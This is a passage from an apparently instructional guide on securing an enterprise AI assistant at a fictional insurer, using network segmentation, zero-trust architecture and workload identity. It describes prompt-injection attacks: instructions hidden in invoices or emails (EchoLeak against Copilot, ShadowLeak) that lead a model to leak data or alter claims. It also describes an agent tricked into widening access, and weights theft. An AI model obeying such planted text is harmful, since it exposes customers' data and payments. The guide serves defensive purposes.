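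The table also omits replies to requests. The index's row shows zero because the index never opens a connection, but the scaffolding retrieves passages from it and puts them into the model's input. An attacker who controls the index can put an instruction in a passage, and the model may respond by requesting a call to the claims tool. The index's blast radius therefore includes the claims tool, even though no network rule connects the two. For an AI system, the team has to trace where text goes as well as which machine can contact which.

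CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) describes four phases for moving from a flat network to a segmented one. The organisation first chooses what to segment, perhaps starting with something easy and leaving critical systems until it has more experience. It then identifies everything the chosen system depends on. Recording traffic gives a first list, but the organisation should also ask the people who run each service, because a week's recording can miss a monthly job. Third, it decides on the segmentation rules. Smaller segments restrict an attacker more but take more work to maintain, while larger ones need closer monitoring. Finally, it tests the rules in a permissive mode, which flags violations without blocking them, before enforcing the rules.

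An outbound allow list applies the same idea to traffic leaving the network. It names the outside destinations that each service may contact and blocks all others. The insurer could build one as follows:

1. Ask the owner of each service which outside addresses it needs, and why. The inference server should need none, because someone can bring in updates through an internal store.
2. Write a rule for each need that names the service, the destination and the person responsible, with a review date.
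3. Send all outgoing traffic through one checkpoint that logs requests outside the list but lets them through. Leave it running past the end of a month.
4. Investigate what turns up, add the legitimate destinations, and start blocking.
5. Treat later blocked attempts as possible signs of a break-in, and delete rules that nobody uses.

The last step is easy to neglect, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may gain unintended access where allow lists are incomplete or outdated. An allow list also controls only where traffic goes first, so a permitted service may pass the data on elsewhere.

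### A separate zone for the weights

The weights store is one of the 12 services, and NSA and its partners want it to have stronger protection than an ordinary network segment provides. They recommend that organisations "aggressively isolate weight storage", for example in a protected vault, in a highly restricted zone (a separate enclave used for nothing else), or with a hardware security module. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device designed to hold encryption keys, so in practice it would hold the key to the insurer's 140-gigabyte file, not the file itself. The agencies also recommend limiting access to a few privileged users under two-person control, so that no one person can act alone on the weights.

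The zone protects the stored file but not the copy in use, because the inference server has to load the weights into memory to answer queries. An attacker who fully controls that server may be able to copy them. Limiting outgoing traffic helps because the file is so large. At 1 gigabit per second, sending out all 140 gigabytes takes about 19 minutes. If the insurer caps the server's outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, it takes about 13 days, and the server can still send text answers easily.

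The agencies give no test for whether the zone is worth its burdens, which include separate machines, a second authorised person for every change, and slower repairs at night. If anyone can download the weights for free, it makes no sense to accept these burdens to keep them secret. The organisation still has to prevent tampering, but it can do that more easily by checking the file's hash against a known value. The zone makes sense if the weights are secret, their theft would do lasting harm, and a capable attacker would plausibly want them. A defence company whose model has learned from classified reports meets all three conditions.

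The insurer is somewhere in between. Its fine-tuned copy of the model may reveal customers' claims, and the insurer cannot recall the file after a theft. But a thief who wants claims would do better to steal the claims database, which holds the same information in readable form. It is probably enough to keep the weights in storage that only the inference server can read and to require two people for any change. A full enclave for the weights would be hard to justify while the database had weaker protection.

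### An index that merges files with different readers

Copying the legal department's files into the shared index removed the boundary that the file server had enforced around them. Network segmentation cannot restore it, because questions from lawyers and claims handlers reach the index from the same scaffolding over the same permitted connection.

The insurer can put the boundary back inside the index program. The importer stores each file's list of permitted readers with every passage, and the index removes passages the user may not read before it returns any results. The order matters because, once the model has read a passage, its answer may reveal the content in other words. The copied lists also go out of date. If somebody leaves the legal department on Monday and the importer runs on Sunday, they keep their access for six days. (How to restrict the account that reads the index is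 a separate question of permissions.)

A separate index for each group of readers gives a clearer boundary, since a fault in one filter can't expose everything. This works well for a few groups that do not overlap, but with dozens of overlapping groups the insurer would store many files several times and would eventually put one in the wrong place. The third option is to leave the most sensitive files out. Microsoft offers a version of this for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which customers can stop from summarising files with certain sensitivity labels. A reasonable design uses the filter for most files and either gives the legal and personnel folders a separate index or leaves them unindexed.

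Even a perfect permission filter checks only who may read a file, not who wrote it. An invoice from an outside garage passes the filter because every claims handler may read it. The index therefore also needs to record where each file came from, so that later components can treat outside text differently.

### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) exposed this gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim got private data out of it by emailing an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email, the text could make Copilot include private data in its answer, in a form that sent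 the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft received a report of the flaw in January 2025 and fixed it in May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

The system allowed every boundary crossing in the attack. The mail server is allowed to accept email from strangers, Copilot is allowed to read the employee's mailbox and files, and the employee is allowed to read the answer. In the final step, a Microsoft service on the browser's list of approved addresses passed the data on. The untrusted text and the private data were both in the model's input, so no network boundary separated them. Ravia writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator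 setting could have prevented the attack.

The official severity scores also reflect uncertainty about the boundary. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) record lists a score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Most of the gap comes from scope, a factor that covers whether the harm spreads beyond the security authority of the flawed component. Microsoft marked the scope as changed, while the database's analysts marked it as unchanged. Both positions are defensible because Copilot had permission to read the data, but the data ended up with someone who had no such permission.

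Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts, and that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They recommend never joining text from external senders directly to internal documents and the user's question. One of their methods is to wrap outside text in tags and instruct the model not to obey it. Microsoft classifies this as a probabilistic defence, so it helps but does not create a security boundary. Excluding outside text from the input does create one, but Copilot then cannot use emails that the employee may want it to read.

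Willison (2025), who had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, gives the rule that a system leaks if it combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The insurer's system needs the first two to compare invoices with estimates, so it has to block the third by using a chat page that loads nothing from outside and a strict list of allowed outbound destinations. The rule doesn't cover other harms, such as a wrong payment caused by a false instruction in an invoice.

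The insurer can deal with both by splitting the component that reads the invoice into two parts. One model call sees only the invoice, has no tools, and returns three fields: a date, a registration number and a total. Ordinary code rejects anything not in the right format, and only these fields reach the second part, which has the estimate and the claims tool. A dishonest garage can still lie about the total, but it can't pass an instruction through a field that accepts only a number. The drawback is that the second part can no longer answer questions about anything else in the invoice.

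An organisation that uses a supplier's hosted agent often cannot redesign it this way, and its own outbound list may not cover the agent's traffic. *ShadowLeak*, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, worked through an email in a connected Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the data left from the supplier's servers, so the customer's own monitoring could miss it entirely. The supplier fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims. The customer's main control in such cases is choosing what to connect to the agent, for example by not giving an agent that can browse the web access to the claims department's mailbox.

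## Zero-trust architecture and how it decides each request

Segmentation cut the insurer's network from 132 possible connections to 14, but a firewall rule that allows one of those connections allows every request made over it. Because the scaffolding may contact the index, the firewall lets through both a search made on behalf of a claims handler and a search by an attacker who has taken over the scaffolding. Under zero trust, a program also checks each request based on the evidence for that request. A zero-trust architecture is an organisation's plan for doing this, including the components, how they work together and the access rules.

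### From the Jericho Forum to NIST

Companies used to protect the edge of their network and leave the inside largely open. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) describes how, in the early 2000s, traffic grew in volume and variety until firewalls became hard to maintain, and the inside of the network was vulnerable. The Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, argued for "de-perimeterisation", which means relying less on a single defence around a large network. It published its plans in its *Visioning White Paper* (2005). *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar idea in the US Defense Department's "black core" strategy, which concentrated on securing individual transactions.

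John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" while he was an analyst at the research firm Forrester. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) compared the usual network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft middle, and illustrated the problem with the case of Philip Cummings. Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software for credit bureaus, so he had the passwords of the bureaus' clients. A criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed kept downloading reports until 2002. The US government put the damage at about 30,000 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million. The requests used valid passwords, so a firewall at the network's edge would probably have let them through.

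Kindervag drew three rules from such cases: secure access to every resource regardless of location, give people the least privilege they need and enforce it strictly, and inspect and log all traffic.

Google then showed that a large company could work this way. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes how Google stopped treating its office network as privileged and made access to internal applications depend on the user and the device.

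NIST Special Publication 800-207 (Rose et al.), the standard reference since August 2020, defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for minimising uncertainty when enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation assumes is already compromised. Zero trust can only reduce uncertainty, because an organisation can never be completely sure who is behind a request.

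### The seven tenets

SP 800-207 sets out seven tenets. In plain words, they are:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect. For the insurer, this includes the index, the weights store and the claims tool.
2. Secure all communication, including traffic inside the company's own network.
3. Grant access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
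4. Decide by rules that take in current facts, such as the state of the device, recent behaviour and reported attacks.
5. Monitor the condition of every device and program, and treat none as trustworthy in itself.
6. Authenticate and authorise before every grant of access, and keep checking while the access lasts.
7. Collect information about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve the rules.

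Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal and accept that an organisation may not fully implement all of them. They apply the tenets only to work done within an organisation or with its partners. If the insurer put a chatbot on its public website, it could not inspect visitors' phones or refuse people with old browsers. It could only control what the chatbot could access.

### How the architecture decides a request

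NIST calls whoever or whatever makes a request the subject. This can be a person, a program or a device, and in practice it is usually a combination, such as a claims handler using a browser on a particular laptop. The policy enforcement point is the gate in front of the resource. The policy decision point has two parts: a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out. They handle a request in this order:

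1. The subject asks for a resource. The enforcement point holds the request, and the resource accepts no connection that bypasses this gate.
2. The enforcement point forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
3. The engine gathers evidence. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), an early draft of a practice guide, lists the requester's identity and role, the device's health and credentials, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location and whether the behaviour is consistent. SP 800-207 adds threat intelligence, such as news of a flaw in the software on the laptop.
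4. The engine grants or denies access and logs the decision. If it grants access, the administrator issues any credential the session needs and tells the enforcement point to open a path. If it denies access, the administrator tells the enforcement point to close the connection.
5. The engine re-evaluates the session while it runs. A time limit, a request for something new or unusual activity can trigger a fresh login or end the session.

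The decision and enforcement components exchange these instructions on a control plane, a network logically separate from the one that carries the organisation's ordinary traffic. An attacker who takes over the index therefore cannot simply order the enforcement components to grant access.

Analyst firm KuppingerCole's review *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture* argues that splitting the decision point in two adds no value and may confuse people. Rose and colleagues note that some products combine the two parts. For a buyer, it matters more whether the system can do both jobs, and in particular whether it can end a session it has already approved.

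The length of a session matters more for AI than for most software. NIST defines zero trust in terms of per-request decisions, but its third tenet grants access per session. A person in a chat window may send ten questions in an hour, while an agent can make hundreds of tool calls. If the insurer's policy engine approves a session at nine in the morning and doesn't reassess it until five, an agent that follows an instruction hidden in an invoice can use that access all day. The insurer can allow a long session for reading ordinary claim documents but require a new decision for each change to a claim.

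### The trust algorithm

The policy engine uses a trust algorithm to turn its evidence into a decision. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and grants access only if the request meets all of them. A score-based algorithm gives each kind of evidence a value and a weight, adds up the weighted values, and grants access if the total exceeds the resource's threshold.

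Suppose the insurer gives identity a weight of 0.4, the device 0.3, behaviour 0.2 and threat information 0.1, and scores each from 0 to 1. (These numbers are invented.) It sets a threshold of 0.65 for searching the index and 0.9 for changing a claim. A handler logs in normally from a laptop that lacks a recent patch, so the device scores only 0.5:

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.85

The handler can search but cannot change claims until the laptop has the patch. A criteria-based rule requiring a fully patched device would have blocked both actions, so scoring lets people keep working. But good marks for identity can also make up for a device that nobody should trust. A laptop that fails every device check still scores 0.70 if the rest of the evidence looks good, which is enough for its user to search the index. An organisation that uses scores should therefore also keep a few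 absolute conditions, such as refusing any device with known malware.

Algorithms also differ in how much history they use. A singular algorithm judges each request alone, which is faster but can miss an attacker who stays within the victim's normal permissions. A contextual algorithm also considers recent activity. In Rose and colleagues' example, an employee in human resources usually opens 20 to 30 records a day, and the system raises an alert when the number suddenly passes 100. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them, but warn that constantly asking users to log in again makes a system hard to use.

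AI makes the history harder to interpret. To answer one question, the insurer's system may retrieve passages from 40 documents that the handler would never have opened. If the policy engine counts those as the handler's own reading, it will either raise false alarms or miss a real theft after someone raises the limit to stop the alarms. The insurer needs separate baselines for what people open and what the scaffolding retrieves for them.

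The insurer will get some rules wrong at first, whichever algorithm it picks. Rose and colleagues expect a tuning phase in which incorrect settings cause the system to block requests it should allow.

### The trust that remains behind each gate

Once a request has passed an enforcement point, it is not checked again until it reaches another. NIST calls the area behind an enforcement point an implicit trust zone and compares it to an airport's departure area, where everyone has been through the same security check and can walk about freely. An enforcement point cannot apply rules to traffic that has already passed it, so the aim is to place it as close to the resource as possible.

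SP 800-207 describes four ways to place the gates:

| Variant | Where the gate sits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Device agent and gateway | Software on the laptop, plus a gateway directly in front of each resource | Needs a well-run programme for managing devices |
| Enclave | One gateway in front of a group of resources | May not protect each resource separately |
| Resource portal | A single portal, with nothing installed on the laptop | Gives little information about the device; attackers can find the portal and flood it |
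| Application sandbox | Approved programs run in a sealed compartment, and the gate refuses all other programs on the device | The organisation must maintain and secure the compartments on every device |

(The "agent" in the first variant is ordinary software that directs the laptop's traffic, with no language model in it.)

An enclave needs only one gateway for the whole AI cluster, but it would put all 12 of the insurer's services in one implicit trust zone, where only the segmentation rules would restrain an attacker. NIST's SP 800-207A (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) extends zero-trust architecture to applications made up of many small services. Each service gets its own identity, and a proxy (a small program that handles the service's traffic) can run beside it as an enforcement point. This shrinks the trust zone from the whole cluster to a single service.

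Even a zone that contains only one service can be too large. If a gate checked only whether someone may search, every document in the index would be in the same zone, so the filter on permitted readers has to check each passage.

The model's input is also an implicit trust zone, because no access check can separate the texts in it while the model reads them. NIST's document does not discuss this case. A zero-trust architecture can control what enters the input and what the output may trigger, but not how one piece of text in the input affects the model's response to another.

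### A claims question, gate by gate

A claims handler asks the insurer's system how much the company approved for a damaged door. In this example, the insurer has put a proxy in front of each service in the cluster and runs one policy engine for all of them.

The front end only displays the chat page, so the first enforcement point is the gateway. The policy engine receives the handler's password and second factor, a certificate that identifies the laptop as the insurer's, the laptop's patch level, and the time and place of the request. Since all of these are normal, the policy administrator opens a session for reading motor claims. The gateway would have refused a request made with a stolen password from an unknown laptop.

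The question then goes to the scaffolding. Its proxy checks the gateway's workload identity (a verifiable identity issued to a program) and the session credential that identifies the handler. The proxy rejects any request sent directly from a laptop, even the handler's own, because that request would have bypassed the gateway's checks and filters.

The inference server's proxy accepts requests only from the scaffolding. If an attacker takes over the document importer and tries to query the model from there, the proxy rejects the query. When the model outputs a request for a document search, that request is only text until the scaffolding acts on it, because the model has no credentials.

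The scaffolding now contacts the index, whose proxy requires both the scaffolding's workload identity and the handler's live session. A program uses delegated credentials to prove that it is acting for a particular person. The proxy rejects any search that isn't made for a handler and any attempt by the scaffolding to change a document. Inside the index, the filter removes passages that this handler isn't allowed to read, such as a lawyer's note on the same claim. The scaffolding then sends the remaining passages to the inference server, whose proxy checks the request again, and the answer goes back to the handler.

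| Enforcement point | Evidence for the decision | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Password, second factor, laptop certificate, patch level, time and place | A valid password from an unknown laptop |
| Proxy at the scaffolding | Gateway's workload identity, handler's session | Requests that bypass the gateway |
| Proxy at the inference server | Scaffolding's workload identity, handler's session | Queries from any other service |
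| Proxy at the index | Scaffolding's workload identity, handler's session | Searches with no handler behind them; changes to documents |
| Filter in the index | List of permitted readers for each passage | Passages this handler may not read |

One question has gone through five checks at the gateway and the proxies, plus the filter. The attacker from the start of this section, who controls the scaffolding, can no longer search the index when no handler is logged in. While handlers are working, the attacker can still misuse their sessions, but only to read what those handlers may read.

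These checks are much less effective against the dishonest garage. Its invoice reaches the index as an ordinary document, the handler has permission to read it, and each program that handles it is the one it claims to be. If the invoice contains an instruction to mark the claim ready for payment, and the handler's session covers such changes, the request will pass every check at the claims tool's proxy. The policy engine can check who is making the request, from what device and for what, but it cannot detect that the instruction came from the garage. Here, though, the handler only asked a question, so the session allows only reading and the proxy refuses the change. If the handler does want to mark the claim ready, the handler confirms it in a separate step outside the model, and the policy engine makes a new decision.

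### What zero trust is not

No single product supplies a zero-trust architecture, although vendors sell products under that name. When NIST surveyed the market for SP 800-207, it found that no vendor offered a complete solution, and that relying on a single vendor might be unwise anyway because the customer could not easily switch. Five years later, NIST's demonstrations still combined products from many companies. An organisation can buy a policy engine, but it must still work out for itself who needs which resource.

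A second factor on the login page improves only one piece of evidence at one checkpoint, though some organisations consider the work done once they add it. Under the third tenet, logging in to one resource does not give access to another, and under the sixth, the checks continue after login. At the insurer, a handler who passes every login check still cannot read the legal department's files.

SP 800-207 treats micro-segmentation, which puts a single resource or a small group behind its own gateway, as one of three approaches to zero-trust architecture. Another relies mainly on identity, and the third on software that reconfigures the network as access decisions change. A full solution has elements of all three. But a traditional firewall rule between two servers does not identify the person behind a request or respond to a recently infected laptop.

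The name also misleads people, because an organisation that adopts zero trust still trusts its policy engine, its login service, whoever issues its certificates and everything inside each implicit trust zone. Kindervag argued more narrowly that trust is a human idea which people should not apply to packets, the small units of data that travel over a network. He even called identity in computer systems "ultimately unknowable". That is hard to reconcile with later designs, which rely heavily on identity. The best answer is probably that identity in these designs is only one piece of evidence among several and is tested repeatedly.

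### Threats to the architecture itself

Rose and colleagues list seven threats to zero-trust architecture. The most obvious target is the decision point. An administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules can open any resource, maliciously or by mistake, and an attacker who controls the policy administrator can do the same. Rose and colleagues recommend monitoring both components and logging every change to their configuration for auditing.

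The decision point can also fail. If every resource needs its approval before accepting a connection, an outage blocks all of these connections. A policy engine that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and the insurer's AI system would be down with it. Running copies in several places reduces this risk, though Rose and colleagues point out that large attacks and operating errors have taken big cloud services offline too.

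An attacker with stolen credentials, or a dishonest employee, can still reach everything the account is allowed to access. The architecture limits how far they can go from there, so attackers will aim for the accounts with the most useful access. At the insurer, these are probably the accounts of handlers who can approve large claims.

Another threat is that much of the traffic on a network may be encrypted or otherwise unreadable to the monitoring tools, leaving only facts such as its source, destination and timing. The information the organisation does collect is valuable to an attacker. The access rules alone show which accounts can open what, so they need some of the tightest protection in the company. Products also often exchange information in proprietary formats, so a customer may find it very expensive to replace a supplier that has a security problem.

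The last threat comes from software agents that administer the architecture. In 2020, Rose and colleagues noted that organisations were using artificial intelligence to manage network security, sometimes in place of a human administrator, and that how such agents should prove their identity was an open issue. They warned that an agent may mistake an attack for normal activity, or the reverse. It may also log in with a simple key where a person would need a second factor, and an attacker could steal that key. An attacker who can interact with the agent might also trick it into granting wider access, which is essentially the attack that became known as prompt injection about two years later.

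The risk is more pressing now that these agents often contain language models and read text from outsiders. Suppose the insurer lets an agent read complaints about blocked access and adjust the rules. Anyone who can submit a complaint can then try to manipulate the agent into opening the claims database. A safer arrangement lets the agent draft changes but requires a person to approve them, and prevents the agent from editing its own permissions.

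### Guides for putting it in place

Rose and colleagues advise starting with three inventories: the people and programs that make requests, the devices and other assets, and the business processes that connect them. Without this information, the policy engine will deny legitimate requests. The organisation then moves one process at a time to zero trust, preferably starting with a low-risk one, and may test the new rules before enforcing them, as with segmentation. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and older perimeter defences indefinitely.

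That advice suits a company installing an AI system, because the cluster is new and has fewer older design choices built into it. The insurer could design the 12 services around zero trust from the start. They would still depend on the company's existing login service and file store, and a weakness in either would affect them too.

*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), the final version of NIST's practice guide SP 1800-35, is the main source for technical examples. NIST worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example implementations from products already on sale, and published the details so that others could copy them. The guide is voluntary, and NIST does not endorse the products. The builds show that the components can work together, but they were demonstrations, so they provide little evidence of how the same design would work over years of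 use at a company with 2,000 employees.

CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model*, now in its second version (April 2023), helps an organisation judge its progress. It covers five areas (identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data) and describes four stages in each: traditional, initial, advanced and optimal. Assessing each area separately is useful because progress is usually uneven. The insurer might be advanced in identity because it bought a good login service, but still traditional in data because nobody has sorted the old shared folders. An AI system that reads those folders will expose the weakness in data.

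NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) is more prescriptive. It arranges the US defence department's 152 zero-trust activities in five phases:

| Phase | Activities | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 14 | Published |
| Phase One | 36 | Published |
| Phase Two | 41 | Published |
| Phases Three and Four | 61 | Possible later |

The first three phases contain the 91 activities of the "target" level, and the other 61 belong to the "advanced" level. The NSA released the guidelines for Phases One and Two on 30 January (NSA, 2026) and opened a web page in May that collects the whole set (NSA, 2026). The guidelines are for the defence department, its suppliers and operators of national security systems. The full list would be far too much for a civilian insurer, but the Discovery phase is worth adopting because it identifies what data, applications, users and programs exist.

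None of these documents was written mainly for AI. In March 2026, Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* announced "Zero Trust for AI", a vendor's design that applies three zero-trust principles to models and agents. "Verify explicitly" means continuously evaluating the identity and behaviour of agents as well as users. "Apply least privilege" means restricting access to models, prompts, plugins and data sources. "Assume breach" means designing systems to withstand prompt injection, poisoned data and attackers who move from one component to another. Microsoft says that only the systematic use of these principles for AI is new.

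The package includes a reference architecture and a workshop that covers 700 security controls. In June, Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* added automated checks for AI and guidance on agent memory, the information an agent keeps between sessions. Microsoft advises treating this memory as a security boundary and recording where its contents came from. This usefully adds to NIST's scheme, because even when a session ends on time, an attacker's instruction can survive in memory and take effect in the next session.

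Still, Microsoft sells many of the products that would implement the design, and its assessment tool examines customers' Microsoft settings. The two announcements include counts of controls and tasks and quotes from satisfied customers, but no figures for how many attacks the design stopped. An organisation can use the list of questions without accepting a Microsoft product as the answer to each.

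### Industrial control systems

A wrong refusal at the insurer wastes a few minutes and irritates someone, but in a chemical plant it could stop an operator from closing a valve. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, calls a blanket application of zero-trust methods from office IT "neither reasonable nor feasible" for operational technology, the systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

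Zero trust is hard to apply to industrial equipment partly because the equipment often stays in service for decades, and many older devices cannot check a user's identity, keep useful logs or encrypt anything. Monitoring the condition of every device, as the fifth tenet requires, can even cause harm, because an ordinary network scan may knock an old controller offline. CISA therefore favours passive monitoring, which reads traffic without sending any, and refers operators to its separate guidance on building an inventory of industrial assets.

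Priorities also differ in industrial networks, many of which send messages with neither authentication nor encryption. CISA puts the addition of digital signatures first, because they show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. If messages are signed but not encrypted, operations can continue when a certificate expires. Encryption can add delay, so CISA reserves it mainly for data that enters or leaves the control network.

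CISA regards a way to bypass the normal access checks in an emergency as non-negotiable. It suggests "break-glass" accounts, which an operator can use when normal access fails, with documented procedures, a limited lifespan and strict auditing. Such an account is a deliberate weakness in the architecture, and a capable attacker will look for it. The argument for accepting it is that locking out an operator could cause physical harm within minutes, while close monitoring gives defenders a chance to catch misuse. This holds only if someone watches the account and changes its password after each use.

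Where a device cannot enforce access rules, the organisation puts controls around it. CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened machine that serves as the only entry point for remote access. The jump host can require a second factor even if the controller behind it has no password. CISA also warns against linking the identity systems of the office and the plant, because intruders have used shared credentials to get from one to the other. Segmentation, which industrial networks have used for decades, also helps, but CISA notes that people misconfigure networks and bridge supposedly isolated ones.

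Suppose a plant wants to install a model that predicts when its pumps will fail. CISA's guidance does not discuss this case, but it observes that industrial networks mostly send data outwards and keep incoming connections to a minimum. The plant can do the same by sending sensor readings to a model on the office side through a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. The model can then warn the engineers but cannot send commands to the pumps. The plant can make the policy engine's rules about who uses the model as strict as it likes, because a wrong refusal would at worst delay a warning. Operators at the controls never need the policy engine's approval to do their work.

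This arrangement no longer works if the model adjusts the pumps directly. Its commands need a path into the control network, and an access check on that path may delay or refuse an important one. The plant would need local controls that keep the pumps within safe limits whether or not a command arrives, and an operator who can override the model without waiting for the policy engine.

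## Identities and permissions for models, agents and services

The proxy in front of the insurer's index allows a search only with proof that the scaffolding sent it and proof that it was made for a claims handler. A separate service has to issue both proofs, and the rights attached to them largely determine how much harm a manipulated model can do.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation decides whether to grant it. After a handler logs in with a password and a second factor, the index must still authorise access to each document. A thief who uses a handler's password defeats authentication. If all 2,000 staff can open a personnel folder, authorisation has failed, and stronger passwords will not fix the problem.

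A user's identity belongs to a person and usually lasts as long as that person's job, while a workload identity belongs to a running program, which may exist for only a few minutes. Delegated authority is permission to act for someone else, within limits and for a set time. The index's proxy requires proof of both a workload identity and delegated authority.

Many people skip these distinctions and give the agent their own password, which NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes as already common. The agent can then do everything its owner can, and the log records its actions as the owner's. An agent that runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's account has the same problem, even if nobody gave it a password.

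### How a program proves who it is

The old method is a static key, a long string that a program sends with each request. NIST points out that such a key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. People also leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If five of the insurer's services share one key, no one can tell from the log which of them made a request, and if the key is stolen, the insurer has to change it in all five at once.

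Short-lived certificates avoid most of this. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open framework for issuing them to programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. At the insurer, the scaffolding would get its identity as follows:

1. An administrator registers the scaffolding with the identity service, describing which program it is, which machines it may run on and under which system account.
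2. When the scaffolding starts, it requests an identity from a small helper program on the same machine. It sends no password.
3. The helper checks with the operating system which program is making the request and compares the answer with the register. This check is called attestation.
4. If the details match, the identity service signs a certificate that links the scaffolding's name to a public key. The scaffolding receives the certificate and the matching private key.
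5. When the scaffolding connects to the index, each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key by signing fresh data. The private key itself never crosses the network.
6. The certificate expires after, say, an hour. The helper obtains a new one before then, so nobody has to remember to do it.

A copied certificate is useless without its private key, and a stolen key stops working when the certificate expires. But an attacker who controls the scaffolding can use its identity until they are removed, because the helper keeps renewing the certificate. Attestation can confirm only that the scaffolding's code is the approved version, and that code will still pass on whatever the model produces after reading a malicious invoice.

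The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend two-way certificate checks for all calls between agents and from agents to services. They also recommend making each agent a distinct principal, meaning an identity with its own keys or certificates. If the insurer runs one agent that compares invoices and another that drafts letters in the same scaffolding, it should give them separate identities so that the letter-writing agent doesn't inherit access to the claims tool. The organisation should keep a register of approved agents, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse any agent or key not on the register.

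### How an agent acts for a user

A workload certificate shows the index that the scaffolding is calling, but not for whom. OAuth, a widely used standard for authorisation, handles this with tokens, which are signed statements of what the holder may do. An extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, lets a program swap a user's token for a narrower one. Suppose a handler asks about a claim:

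1. The handler logs in, and the login service issues a token that names the handler and is valid for the AI application.
2. The scaffolding sends this token back to the login service, along with its own workload credential, and requests a token for searching the index.
3. The login service checks that the handler's token is genuine and current, that the scaffolding may act for handlers, and that both of them may search the index.
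4. It issues a new token that names the handler as the subject and the scaffolding as the actor. The token works only at the index, only for searching, and only for five minutes.
5. The index's proxy checks the signature, the destination and the expiry time, and confirms that the actor in the token matches the certificate on the connection.
6. The index then returns only passages that the handler may read.

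| Field | Token from login | Token for the index |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Handler | Handler |
| Actor | None | Scaffolding |
| Valid at | AI application | Index |
| Permits | Using the assistant | Searching |
| Lifetime | Eight hours | Five minutes |

The third step provides most of the security. The new token should carry only the rights that the handler and the scaffolding both have and that the task needs. For example, a senior manager may be able to delete documents, but the scaffolding can't do it for them unless the insurer has given it that right too. The standard defines how to request and issue the token but leaves limiting its rights to the organisation, so a carelessly configured login service will issue correctly formatted tokens that are far too broad.

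With delegation, the actor field lets an investigator distinguish a search the handler ran directly from one the scaffolding ran for them. Token exchange also permits impersonation, where the new token names only the handler, so every later service treats the scaffolding as the handler.

Anyone who holds an ordinary token can still use it, as with a static key. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, another OAuth extension, ties a token to a private key so that a thief needs both. Rich Authorization Requests, also covered in the NIST post, make permissions more exact. For example, a token can permit marking a single claim ready for payment up to the approved estimate, whereas a traditional token might permit "change claims". Transaction Tokens, which are still under development, are meant to carry this information through a chain of services so that rights become narrower each time one service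 passes the request to the next.

Delegation chains can get long. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several people within one task and pass work to subagents whose permissions derive from its own. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors would allow agents to delegate without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

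Some programs do not act for a user. The insurer's document importer runs at night with only its own rights, which are broad because it needs to read every file it indexes. Segmentation already confines the importer to the file store and the index. The insurer can also give the importer read-only access to the file store and run no language model inside the importer.

### Roles and attributes

The login service and the index still need rules about who may do what. With role-based access control, an administrator gives each role a set of permissions and assigns people to roles. With attribute-based access control, access depends on facts about the user, the resource and the circumstances. NSA and its partners recommend role-based or, preferably, attribute-based access control where feasible.

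Suppose a motor claims handler asks the assistant for the medical report on an injury claim. The handler's team owns the claim, but the handler has not taken the insurer's training on medical records.

| | Role-based | Attribute-based |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Motor claims handlers may read motor claim files | A handler may read a file if their team owns the claim and the claim is open; medical files also require training |
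| Facts needed | Handler's role, type of file | Also the team, claim owner, claim status, file label and training record |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

The insurer could refuse the same request using roles, but it would need one for each combination of team and training status. With 20 teams, that makes 40 roles, and each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number. Administrators tend to give up eventually and assign people a broader role.

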